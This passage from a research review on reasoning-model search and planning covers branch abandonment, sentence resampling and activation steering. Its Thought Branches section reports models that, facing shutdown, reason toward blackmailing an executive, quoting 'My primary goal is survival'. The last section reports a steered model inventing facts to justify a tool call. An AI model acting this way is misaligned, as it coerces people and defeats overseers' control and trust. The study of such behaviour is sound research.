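With $q = 0.95$ and a single solution, the chance of success is 63% at depth 10, 38% at depth 20 and 14% at depth 40. With five solutions it is 99%, 91% and 52%. A test of shallow problems with several solutions would therefore make a wandering solver look reliable. These figures overstate the benefit of extra solutions because the formula treats the five as independent. Solutions in a tree share their early branches, so one early miss can lose several at once.

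Lu and colleagues asked six models, from an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 to OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. The share of orderings that each model found fell as the number of orderings grew. This fits the argument, but listing more orderings also takes a longer output, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Their work is a position paper from a workshop, and most of its other evidence is individual traces chosen to illustrate a type of error.

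A steep fall in accuracy can have causes other than missed branches. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B a very simple version of the box-pushing game Sokoban, with one box in a straight corridor. Performance dropped consistently once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, although a corridor has almost no branches to miss. They attributed most of the errors to miscounting the squares. A constant chance of error at each step, whatever the type of error, makes the success rate fall exponentially with the number of steps.

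Lu and colleagues also saw models drop a promising path midway and start an unrelated one. They left this "premature abandonment" out of their list of errors because it was hard to define, detect and measure.

### Rebuilding the search from the text

*ARBOR*, published by Huihan Li and colleagues in October 2026, measures it by turning each trace into a tree of reasoning states. The main results come from 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B, with three traces per puzzle, on three tasks:

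- ZebraLogic puzzles give clues about a row of houses, and the model must work out who lives where and what belongs to whom. Each puzzle has one solution.
- The 24 Game is the Game of 24 that Cheng and colleagues used: make 24 from four numbers, using each once.
- PlanBench asks for a list of actions that turns one arrangement, often of stacked blocks, into another.

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, first labels each step of the trace with one of seven operations and notes the fact, number, action or subgoal that the step concerns. An ordinary program then applies the operations to the tree in order:

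| Operation | What the step does | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | Adds a new result | Creates a node under the result it depends on |
| Assume | Supposes something in order to explore it | Opens a branch |
| Verify | Checks a result | Records the verdict on that result's node |
| Prune | Rejects a result or assumption | Closes its node and everything below it |
| Confirm | Commits to an answer | Marks a node as the answer |
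| Restate | Repeats a result without deriving it again | Records the repetition |
| Meta | Makes a remark with no content, such as "Let me think" | None |

Each node holds the whole state at that point, such as the numbers still unused in the 24 Game, so the program can recognise the same calculation when it is written differently. In one trace, the model tries (3 × 2) × (3 + 2), gets 30 and rejects it, then three steps later proposes (2 * 3) * (2 + 3). The program attaches both to the same node and records the second as a repetition.

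A node is viable if a correct, complete solution can still be reached from its state. On ZebraLogic, the program checks the state against the puzzle's only solution. On the 24 Game, it works through the arithmetic of the remaining numbers, and on PlanBench, it runs a conventional planner from the current arrangement. This test establishes whether a solution exists, whereas Peng and colleagues' forced continuations tested whether the model could find one. A solution may exist that the model can't find, so the two methods may give different counts of viable abandoned approaches.

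### Leaving a branch, a subgoal or a finished answer

The program looks for three kinds of unfinished business:

- Branch abandonment: the model leaves a hypothesis that could still lead to a correct solution. This counts even if the model comes back later.
- Subgoal abandonment: the model drops a subgoal that it could still achieve and never completes it.
- Post-answer attempt: the model has a correct, complete solution but starts searching elsewhere or checks it again.

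Li and colleagues file all three under underthinking, though they note that other papers would call the third overthinking.

A ZebraLogic trace shows how the tree separates premature switches from justified ones. At step 66, Qwen3-8B splits the puzzle into two cases. It leaves Case 2 at step 86 while that case is still viable, so this switch is premature. The puzzle's only solution lies in Case 2, so Case 1 is bound to fail. While working on Case 1, the model repeats at steps 87 and 88 what it established at step 68, and at step 90 it contradicts the assumption that defines the case. It rejects Case 1 at step 112, so its switch away from that case at step 113 is justified. Steps 86 and 113 both contain a switch word, so a method that looks only for such words would not distinguish them.

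In the 24 Game, a model that abandons a workable approach may switch to one that is just as good. Given 1, 7, 8 and 12, the model tried 12 × 2, which required making 2 from the other three numbers. It found that 7 − 1 is 6, made two more vague suggestions and switched to 12 − 8 = 4. The switch was premature because 8 − 7 + 1 = 2, but the new branch was also viable because 4 × (7 − 1) = 24. Such a switch loses some work but leaves the model no further from an answer.

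A subgoal in the 24 Game is usually a number to make from the remaining numbers. Given 8, 8, 8 and 11, the model wrote at step 12 that 8 × 3 is 24 and asked how to get 3 from the other numbers. That can't be done, so dropping the subgoal was justified. But the model never closed it, and at step 76 it presented 8 × 3 = 24 as "another idea". *ARBOR* classes this as subgoal churn, a form of repetition in which the model sets a subgoal again after working on others, without having made progress on it. Churn occurred in 45% of traces on the 24 Game and 15% on PlanBench.

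### Justified switches among the switch words

Across the three tasks, 50% of the steps with switch words abandoned a branch that could no longer reach a correct solution (58% on ZebraLogic, 47% on the 24 Game and 51% on PlanBench). These switches are defined as justified, so a penalty such as TIP would discourage about as many justified switches as others.

The program had ruled these branches out, but the model may have left a branch without detecting that it could not lead to a solution. A switch that counts as justified can therefore still be due to luck.

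The remaining switches were not all premature either. Only 3.3% of the steps with switch words met *ARBOR*'s definition of branch or subgoal abandonment, which requires the model to leave a particular hypothesis or subgoal, not just pause or change its wording. Switch words appeared on only a quarter of the abandonment steps the program found, while switches it detected from movement around the tree covered 67% of those steps. Of the switches detected from movement, 61% moved away from a dead branch.

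Li and colleagues also count wrongly rejecting a viable branch as a separate failure, because the model gives a false reason for leaving. These rejections occurred in 30% of traces and are premature switches in the ordinary sense, so counting only branch abandonment understates how often the model left a branch that could have worked.

### Returns and detours

The model came back to many of the branches it had abandoned, but hardly ever to abandoned subgoals:

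| Qwen3-8B | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with an abandoned branch | 44% | 60% | 38% | 47% |
| Abandoned branches the model returned to | 43% | 71% | 22% | – |
| Median detour after abandoning a branch, as a share of the trace | 22.8% | 12.5% | 37.6% | 20.8% |
| Traces with an abandoned subgoal | – | 31% | 4% | 16% |
| Abandoned subgoals the model resumed | – | – | – | 6% |
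| Median detour after abandoning a subgoal, as a share of the trace | – | 47.8% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

The program doesn't track subgoals on ZebraLogic, and Li and colleagues report the 6% only for the other two tasks combined. That figure is low partly because the program doesn't count a subgoal as abandoned if the model drops it but later returns to it and completes it.

Subgoal abandonment was also rare, happening about once in 700 steps on the 24 Game and once in 11,000 on PlanBench. But the median detour after it was longer on PlanBench (2,825 tokens) than on the 24 Game (1,381 tokens).

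A detour starts when the model leaves a subgoal and ends when it returns, or at the end of the trace if it never does. The model never resumed 94% of abandoned subgoals, so their detours include everything that came afterwards, even successful work on another approach. If a model drops a subgoal halfway through a trace and then solves the puzzle a different way, the program records a detour of 50%. The 46.7% figure therefore mostly reflects how early in a trace the model dropped its subgoals. It doesn't mean that finishing them would have saved nearly half the tokens, and Li and colleagues caution that the measure doesn't show that abandoning subgoals caused the model to use those tokens.

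The same applies to branches, though less strongly. The median detour is shortest on the 24 Game, where the model usually returns, and longest on PlanBench, where it usually doesn't. Comparing traces that continue from the same point with and without the switch would give a fairer estimate of waste.

Returns to missed branches also weaken Lu and colleagues' argument, which assumes that a missed branch is lost for good. Suppose a solver misses a needed branch 5% of the time at each level, but returns to 70% of those branches and then treats them properly. The chance of losing a branch for good falls to 1.5% per level, and the chance of solving a depth-40 problem with one solution rises from 14% to 55%. With PlanBench's 22% return rate, the chance of solving the problem rises only to 21%. These are upper estimates, because a model that returns to a branch may abandon it again.

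The model was much less likely to return to a branch it had wrongly rejected than to one it had left without giving a reason. It returned to 21% of the wrongly rejected branches on ZebraLogic, 18% on the 24 Game and 1.5% on PlanBench. Giving a false reason seems to keep the model away longer, although the branches it wrongly rejects may also be harder to recognise as promising later.

The model also returned to parts of the tree that contained no solution, re-entering them 23% of the time after leaving. In 78% of these returns, it had never marked the part as closed. Monti and colleagues saw a more extreme version in their corridors, where models often repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens. This is wandering in Lu and colleagues' sense. But returns accounted for only about 16% of the tokens that *ARBOR* attributes to dead ends, and most of the rest came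 from first visits.

Some of that first visit is unavoidable, because a solver often has to work through a branch to discover that it fails. Even so, these traces had at least as much trouble leaving bad branches as staying with good ones. On ZebraLogic, 58% of the tokens in traces that hit the token limit went to dead ends, compared with 25% in traces that finished. When traces of the same puzzle were compared, the median number of dead-end tokens was 5,065 for those that hit the limit and 2,588 for those that finished.

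### The link with wrong answers

Li and colleagues used odds ratios to measure whether traces with an abandonment were more likely to be wrong, comparing traces on the same task and adjusting for length. The odds of a wrong answer are the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same with or without an abandonment, and a ratio of 1.24 would raise a 20% chance of a wrong answer to about 24%.

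Branch abandonment had no clear association with wrong answers (odds ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.20). The evidence that subgoal abandonment goes with wrong answers is weak. Its overall odds ratio was 1.24 (1.03 to 1.46), but the association was not significant on the 24 Game or PlanBench alone. Comparing traces of the same puzzle, among puzzles the model solved only some of the time, gave an odds ratio of 1.18 (0.89 to 1.56).

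The results for branches differ between tasks, which the overall figure doesn't show. Traces with an abandoned branch were significantly less likely to be wrong on the 24 Game and significantly more likely to be wrong on PlanBench. The 24 Game also had the highest rate of return, and PlanBench the lowest. Abandoning a branch may do little harm when the model tends to come back or has other solutions available, and more harm when neither is true. Three tasks are too few to establish this, particularly as they differ in many other ways. For example, Qwen3-8B solved 78% of the 24 Game puzzles but produced a valid plan for only 26% of the PlanBench ones.

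Errors in the reasoning itself were more strongly linked to wrong answers. Deriving something that the established results did not allow had an odds ratio of 2.90. On the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on at least one such step, compared with 1% of right answers.

Post-answer attempts had an odds ratio of 0.08 because a model can continue past a correct solution only after finding one, and most traces that find one end correctly. The low ratio is therefore not evidence that these attempts prevent errors. Among traces that ended in a wrong answer or hit the token limit, 31% on the 24 Game, 17% on ZebraLogic and 15% on PlanBench had contained a complete, correct solution, so the model would have succeeded if it had stopped there.

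### Why the first study pointed to accuracy

Wang and colleagues concluded that premature switching lowers accuracy, while *ARBOR* finds that it mainly increases token use. The findings differ partly because the original underthinking score ignores premature switches in traces that reach correct answers. In *ARBOR*'s data, those traces often contain abandoned approaches too, so an abandoned approach is a weak predictor of whether the final answer will be correct.

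Trace length matters as well, since only *ARBOR* adjusts for it. But this adjustment can remove a real effect. If abandoning a branch makes a trace longer and so gives the model more chances to make a mistake, comparing traces of equal length hides that harm.

The odds ratios for wrong answers also leave out every trace that hit the token limit, which was 8,192 tokens on ZebraLogic and the 24 Game and 16,000 on PlanBench. On ZebraLogic, 27% of traces hit the limit, and these made up most of the failures. Leaving them out matters because abandoning branches or subgoals can use up tokens the model needs to reach an answer. Li and colleagues compared traces that hit the limit with traces that finished, and found odds ratios of 0.64 for branch abandonment and 1.18 for subgoal abandonment, though the second was not significant. But this comparison also adjusts for length, and few finished traces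 are as long as those that hit the limit, so it can't settle whether abandonment causes failures by using up tokens.

Finally, different kinds of search work better on different tasks. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to convert traces from five models into trees, then measured the distance, or jump, between successive attempts. On the 24 Game, longer jumps were associated with success. Picking the response with the longest jumps out of three, instead of taking a majority vote, raised accuracy from 76% to 82% for QwQ-32B and from 77% to 84% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. During reinforcement learning on the 24 Game, a small Qwen3 model's jumps grew longer. On MATH500, where problems usually have only one or two workable routes, a larger Qwen3 model's jumps grew shorter.

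The two findings are compatible because a premature switch does less harm in a puzzle with several solutions, where each attempt takes little work, than in a contest problem where one long derivation leads to the answer. The accuracy gains from TIP came from an intervention, whereas *ARBOR* reports associations in puzzles and does not test whether preventing an abandonment changes the outcome.

### The state just before an abandonment

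To see whether abandonment is predictable, Li and colleagues compared steps where it occurred with steps where it could have but did not. They matched each abandonment to five comparison steps by task, operation and position in the trace, then trained a classifier on the state of the tree and the recent operations.

On the 24 Game, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91, meaning it had a 91% chance of ranking a randomly chosen abandonment above a randomly chosen comparison step. Guessing would give 0.5. A classifier given only the operation labels and the position reached 0.81, and one given only the previous operation reached 0.63. Li and colleagues attribute the full tree's advantage mainly to its record of whether the model had verified its current step. The model tended to abandon a branch at a step with nothing tried below it and no verdict recorded. In the example with 1, 7, 8 and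 12, the model made a suggestion and moved on without testing it.

Switching like this, without new evidence, goes against the ratio rule from search theory. It also suggests a narrower version of TIP, which Li and colleagues propose but have not tested. This version would apply only while the current step has no verdict, so it would not penalize switches that follow a failed check.

Such a rule would raise many false alarms. The best single rule in Li and colleagues' analysis caught 64% of the abandonments, and 47% of the steps it flagged were abandonments, in a sample where one step in six was an abandonment. If one step in fifty were an abandonment and the rule's error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of the flagged steps would be abandonments. The strong result also covers just one task. Li and colleagues report no comparable estimate for branch abandonment on ZebraLogic or PlanBench,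 or for subgoal abandonment on any task.

### How reliable the labels are

The viability test is exact only if the tree matches the trace. The labelling model agreed with the reference labels on at least 89% of steps on each task, counting mix-ups that don't change the tree as agreement. Li and colleagues developed the labelling on the same reference traces, so it could be less accurate on new ones.

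The results were less favourable when people checked them. Four researchers in language processing read flagged steps in context and judged whether the model had left an approach that could still work. They confirmed 14 of the 44 *ARBOR* abandonments they could decide on (32%), and 12 of 44 steps flagged by switch words (27%). With samples this small, a difference of two steps is no evidence that *ARBOR* is more precise. *ARBOR* did catch more of the confirmed cases, 71% compared with 62% for switch words.

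The annotators may have misjudged some of these steps, because the text seldom shows whether a branch could still succeed. For 11 cases they had been unable to decide, they looked at the branch's history and the program's result. They then decided nine, and seven of those decisions matched the program's result. Other disagreements were about whether the model had left the branch at all. In five of the steps that one annotator rejected, the model still seemed to be finishing its approach.

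The odds ratios near 1 could mean that premature switching does little harm to accuracy on these puzzles, or that the labels are too noisy to show the harm. If many of the flagged steps are not really abandonments, and the mislabelled steps are scattered across right and wrong traces, they would pull the odds ratios towards 1 even where there is a real association.

All the traces come from Qwen3 models, and the larger models did not abandon viable work less often than the smaller ones. The 1.7-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter models abandoned branches at about the same rate per step. Subgoal abandonment was roughly 1.6 times as frequent at 8 billion parameters as at 1.7 billion and levelled off beyond that, though the confidence interval for the increase only just excludes no change.

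An abandonment rate measured on Qwen3 may not hold for other model families. *Re-Search* (2026) tracked how six newer models searched in a game of yes-or-no questions. GPT-oss-120B left its current branch about 30% of the time whether the last answer was yes or no, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models rarely left a branch even after a no. The stronger models followed up a yes much more often than a no.

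The method also needs a puzzle with a finite set of states and answers that a program can check. That excludes most of mathematics, where the opposite failure may be more common. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, by Chenkang, Yu and colleagues, found that in 89% of failures on a selected set of mathematics problems, the model had committed to an early error that its later checks and alternative attempts did not correct.

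## Whether plan sentences steer the steps that follow

A program can check whether a model finished a subgoal in a puzzle, but not whether announcing the subgoal affected the steps that followed. The model might have taken the same steps without the announcement. One way to test this is to remove the plan sentence, let the model continue without it, and measure how often the rest of the trace changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method, called resampling, to 20 mathematics traces.

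### Comparing continuations with and without a sentence

For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations starting just after it and 100 starting just before it. When a continuation starts before the sentence, the model writes a replacement, which may say the same thing as the original. They therefore discarded replacements that were too close in meaning. They used an embedding model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. A replacement counted as different if its similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median in their data.

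They then compared the final answers. Let $P(a)$ be the share of continuations that end in answer $a$ after a different sentence, and $Q(a)$ the share after the original one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

A sentence's counterfactual importance, as Bogdan and colleagues define it, is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and increases as the distributions differ more.

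Suppose a problem has only two likely answers, and a sentence raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 60%. With natural logarithms, its importance is 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.4), or about 0.18. A sentence that lowers the share from 60% to 30% scores about 0.19. A plan that makes the model more likely to be wrong can therefore score as high as one that makes it more likely to be right.

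The same continuations can show whether a sentence $S$ makes a particular later sentence $F$ more likely:

$$\text{importance}(S \to F) = \Pr(F \text{ appears} \mid S \text{ kept}) - \Pr(F \text{ appears} \mid S \text{ replaced})$$

Here $F$ "appears" if the continuation contains a sentence whose similarity to $F$ is at least 0.8. In one problem, the task is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model wrote a plan to "count the number of 4's in the units place", and this sentence raised the probability of a later one, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39.

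Sentences expressing doubt had effects of similar size. Later in the same trace, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of each of five checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32.

### Plans and doubts matter more than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one correct trace and one incorrect one. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so resampling every sentence 100 times takes nearly 290,000 continuations, which helps explain why the study covers only ten problems.

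GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Calculations made up 33%, recalled facts 20%, plans 16%, and doubt or backtracking 14%. Plans and doubts had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Unlike resampling, this method finds that calculations change the answer most, because a model that has to answer immediately benefits from having just worked out a number. But if the plan three sentences earlier made that calculation almost certain, removing the calculation changes little because the model will do it again, so resampling attributes the effect to the plan.

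The filter leaves fewer replacements for calculations, because the model tends to write the same calculation again. Small samples usually inflate the KL divergence, since chance differences between the two sets of answers count as real ones. That would make calculations look more important than they are, so sample size can't explain why plans scored higher.

Position could explain some of the gap between plans and calculations, because a sentence written before the answer is settled is more able to change it. The researchers don't report comparing the two at the same point in a trace, though they did exclude everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

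The categories also overlap. GPT-4o's instructions put "proposing alternative plans" in the doubt category, yet it labelled one sentence that begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate" as a plan. The important sentences may be those that set or change the direction of the work, whichever label they received.

The choice of problems matters too, because hardly any sentence can change the answer much when a model nearly always solves the problem. Other tasks may also leave less room for a change of direction. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that only 15–34% of traces about whether to comply with a possibly harmful request ever moved between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance.

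### Looking inside the model

*Thought Anchors* also uses two methods that examine the model's internal workings. Attention heads are the components of a language model that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Bogdan and colleagues identified "receiver heads", which repeatedly attend to the same few sentences, and found that these heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks. Sentences that received more of this attention also tended to have larger effects on later sentences in the resampling data, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation.

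Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when the researchers chose receiver heads, and to 37% when they chose mostly other heads from the same layers. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, though the difference was clear only when over a quarter of the model's heads were disabled.

The remaining method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's token probabilities change in each later sentence. Its results also correlated weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may distort the results. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that the method measures changes across all possible next tokens, rather than the effect on the sentence the model actually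 wrote.

A later comparison further weakens the case for attention blocking. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to mark which steps of a trace build on which earlier ones, then tried to predict these links using attention-blocking scores from QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The scores did no better than picking the nearest earlier steps. Of 30 examined pairs with very high scores but no marked link, only 23% were links that the annotation had missed. Resampling therefore provides the stronger evidence that plans affect what follows, and the internal measurements add only modest support.

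### How many bits 66666 has

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five hexadecimal digits corresponds to four bits, for a total of 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in four-bit form and its leading zero doesn't count.

The 14-billion-parameter model reached 19 in this trace, by a roundabout route:

| Sentences | What the model writes | Bits |
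|---|---|---|
| 2–11 | Plans to multiply the number of digits by four, and does so | 20 |
| 12 | Wants to make sure, by converting the number or checking for a leading zero | |
| 13–14 | Proposes calculating the value in decimal instead | |
| 15–33 | Finds that the value is 419,430 | |
| 34–41 | Places this between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288 | 19 |
| 42–45 | Notices the conflict with the earlier answer | 19 or 20 |
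| 46–63 | Repeats the conversion and the comparison | 19 |
| 64–73 | Looks for the reason and suggests leading zeros | 19 or 20 |

The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively" and has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The model had already expressed doubt in sentence 12, but accuracy rose only when it named a different method. After sentence 73, every continuation gave 19 as the answer.

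Both plans steered the work that followed. The plan in sentence 3, to count the digits and multiply, led the model to 20, and the plan in sentence 13 led it to 19. A reader who stopped at sentence 3 would have predicted the next eight sentences well but gotten the final answer wrong. How far ahead a reader can predict from a plan depends on whether another plan replaces it.

The switch at sentence 13 also fits poorly with the idea that leaving a viable approach is a mistake. Counting bits digit by digit was still viable, because the model only had to drop one zero, and sentence 12 had already mentioned leading zeros. By that standard the switch was premature, yet it greatly improved the model's chances. TIP, the penalty on switch words, would have made the switch less likely, since "Alternatively" came well within the first 600 tokens. One could also read sentence 13 as a check on a finished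 answer, because the model then writes that it wants to "cross-verify".

Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model wrote when they resampled at this point. One was "The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110", which shows the zero that the model needed to remove, but that continuation still ended in a wrong answer. Two of the five led to 19, including one that proposed converting to decimal. Five examples are too few to compare the approaches, but they illustrate how an approach that can work may still be unlikely to succeed for a particular model.

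The model didn't lose the idea in sentence 12 either. It put off checking the leading zero for more than 50 sentences, until a conflict between its two answers prompted it to return to the idea. Blocking attention to sentence 12 had a marked effect on sentence 66, where the model suggests that "leading zeros are not counted".

### Ideas that return after removal

Such returns can make resampling underestimate an idea's importance. If the researchers remove sentence 13 and the model proposes the decimal conversion three sentences later, the continuation still counts as one without the sentence, even though it contains the idea.

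In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample repeatedly because the idea in a removed sentence can return in the new continuation. They search each continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If the match is close enough, they resample from that point, and they repeat this until there is no close match. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. They then recalculate the original sentence's importance using only continuations in which its content never returns.

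Macar and colleagues' main test uses a decision rather than a mathematics problem. A model handling email for a fictional company learns that it will be shut down at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence had roughly the same importance. With the stricter comparison, plans such as "send an email to Kyle threatening to expose his affair" were harder to remove than other sentences, and removing them for good changed the outcome much more. Statements of motive such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds of removal, and removing them barely changed the outcome, with KL divergences of around 0.001 to 0.003.

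Plans may appear to matter more than statements about survival partly because of the method. A model that can never mention threatening the executive has few ways to arrive at a threatening email, but a model can easily write one without saying it wants to survive. The result is good evidence that the models needed to think of the plan before carrying it out, but weaker evidence that any one plan sentence committed them to it, because the same idea could have come up elsewhere in the reasoning.

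Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to deter the model, such as doubts, ethical concerns and suggestions of another approach. Some were handwritten, and others were sentences that the model itself produced when they resampled from that point. They judged the immediate effect by comparing the 128 characters on either side of the insertion:

| Inserted sentence | Plan changed at once, blackmail test | Plan changed at once, MATH |
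|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Resampled from the model | 67.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail test, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as sentences the model wrote itself did. But the handwritten sentences hardly affected how often the model went on to blackmail, while its own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. So a model can change its plan in the next sentence and still do what it would have done otherwise. This may help explain why Jeon and colleagues gained nothing by inserting "Wait" into failed mathematics traces.

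### Plans, failures and replacement plans

Resampling measures how much a sentence matters, but not what its role is. *ReasoningFlow* (June 2026) describes the roles. Lee and colleagues split each trace into steps, many shorter than a sentence, and drew labelled links between them. Several of the 14 kinds of link involve plans:

- **Execute** runs from a plan to the step that starts to carry it out.
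- **Decompose** runs from a broad plan to a smaller one within it.
- **Proceed** runs from a result or an obstacle to the plan that it prompts.
- **Verify** runs from a step to a plan to check it.
- **Backtrack** runs from a plan to the alternative that replaces it.

In one example, the model writes that the problem gives no specific frequency. A "proceed" link connects this obstacle to a new plan, which is to use the frequency at a certain point in the waveform. A failure can thus lead to the next plan. Unlike a count of switch words, the link records why the model changed course.

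They applied the scheme to 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B), on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and a set of debating questions. On average, models checked an intermediate step 19.1 times per trace and a complete answer 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step partway through, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps contributed to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals.

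Averaged over the three reasoning models and the two question sets with right answers, 79.6% of wrong steps had no marked chain of links to the final answer. On GPQA, the figure was between 75% and 86% for each reasoning model, compared with 29% and 39% for the two conventional models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B.

Lee and colleagues checked 30 of these unused errors by hand. In 40% of cases, the error was unused because the model had moved to a different strategy. The model had corrected the error directly in another 33% and rejected the assumption behind it in 10%. Replacing a plan is therefore one of the main ways these models stop relying on their mistakes. The links record only what the text builds on, though, and the experiments that removed failed branches suggest that abandoned text can influence later reasoning without such a link.

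The frequencies depend on automatic labels. People who annotated the same traces separately agreed closely on the links, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best language model did less well, with an F1 score of 0.65 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the model's links that were right with the share of the human links that it found. In a later check of 30 traces, a person corrected the automatic links, which scored 0.87 against the corrected version, but people who edit existing labels tend to accept some that they would not have chosen themselves.

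### Starting a plan and completing it

An "execute" link usually spans only a step or two. In the 66666 trace, it would connect "Let me compute each term" to the first term. The link would be the same if the model had computed only three of the five terms before turning to something else. Frequent "execute" links would therefore show that models start the work they announce, but not whether they finish it.

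Counterfactual importance has the same limitation. A plan that the model drops halfway can still have a large effect on the answer, for example by using up tokens or by producing a result that a later approach needs. A model can also complete a plan that barely affects the answer, because other approaches lead to the same answer.

A model can also complete its plan and still get the wrong answer. In the page-numbering problem, the model counted the 4s in the units place, as it had planned, but it found 48 instead of 49. It therefore got a difference of 89 instead of the correct 90.

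Resampling could measure completion if the later sentence $F$ were the one that states the planned result. In the 66666 trace, sentence 13 announces a plan to find the decimal value and sentence 33 states it, so the test would measure how much sentence 13 raises the probability of sentence 33. Repeating this for many plans would show whether announcing a subgoal makes a model more likely to reach it. *ARBOR* checks whether models reach their subgoals in puzzles, but it doesn't remove the announcements to see what changes. *Thought Anchors* removes them, but it reports effects on the answer by sentence category, and effects on particular later steps mainly through examples.

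## Whether the direction is set before the plan is written

The resampling experiments found that replacing a plan sentence often changes the rest of a trace. But whatever led the model to write that sentence may already have set its direction. For example, when a model writes "I'll find the two numbers first", its activations (the numbers it computes at each token to get next-token probabilities) may already favour the quadratic so strongly that it would have taken that route without the sentence.

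### A plan that causes and a plan that reports

A plan sentence could cause the steps that follow it, or it could report a direction that the activations had already set. The two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Experiment | If the plan causes | If the plan reports |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the sentence with a different plan | The later steps follow the new plan | The model returns to its original approach |
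| Change the earlier activations but keep the same sentence | The later steps still follow the sentence | The later steps depart from the sentence |

Changing the activations and then letting the model write freely does not show which of the two hypotheses is correct, because a new plan and new steps would appear together under either one.

The activations just before a trace begins depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in every run. If a model calls a tool in nine runs out of ten, those activations can explain the 90% rate, but which run is the exception depends on the words the model sampled.

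This limits what a successful prediction can show. Suppose half the prompts lead to a tool call in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%. Someone who could read the activations perfectly would predict the action correctly 90% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.90. Each run would still have a 10% chance, once the trace began, of ending in the less likely action.

### Predicting and changing tool calls

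Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early decisions in two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the decision from the model's activations just before the first word of the trace. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

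Some of this success may come from obvious features of the prompt. One of the benchmarks, When2Call, includes prompts that offer no tools, whose outcome is easy to predict. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that uses only the text. Before a reasoning model had written anything, a probe predicted whether it would intervene or abstain with an AUROC of 0.66, hardly better than the text classifier's 0.63. The probe reached 0.997 when the model had to answer without reasoning, so it predicted the decision reliably only when no reasoning followed.

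Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried to change the decisions. They averaged the activations $h$ from before the trace over examples that led to a tool call, did the same for examples that did not, and took the difference as a steering vector:

$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest settings, on 100 examples for each figure, these shares of decisions flipped:

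| Model and benchmark | Tool call to none (%) | No tool call to one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself.

The traces changed along with the decisions. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. With the vector added, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models judged how the traces had changed. They agreed on 58 of the 62 When2Call examples in which Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool, and in 53 of those 58 they found that it had invented facts or user intentions to support the call.

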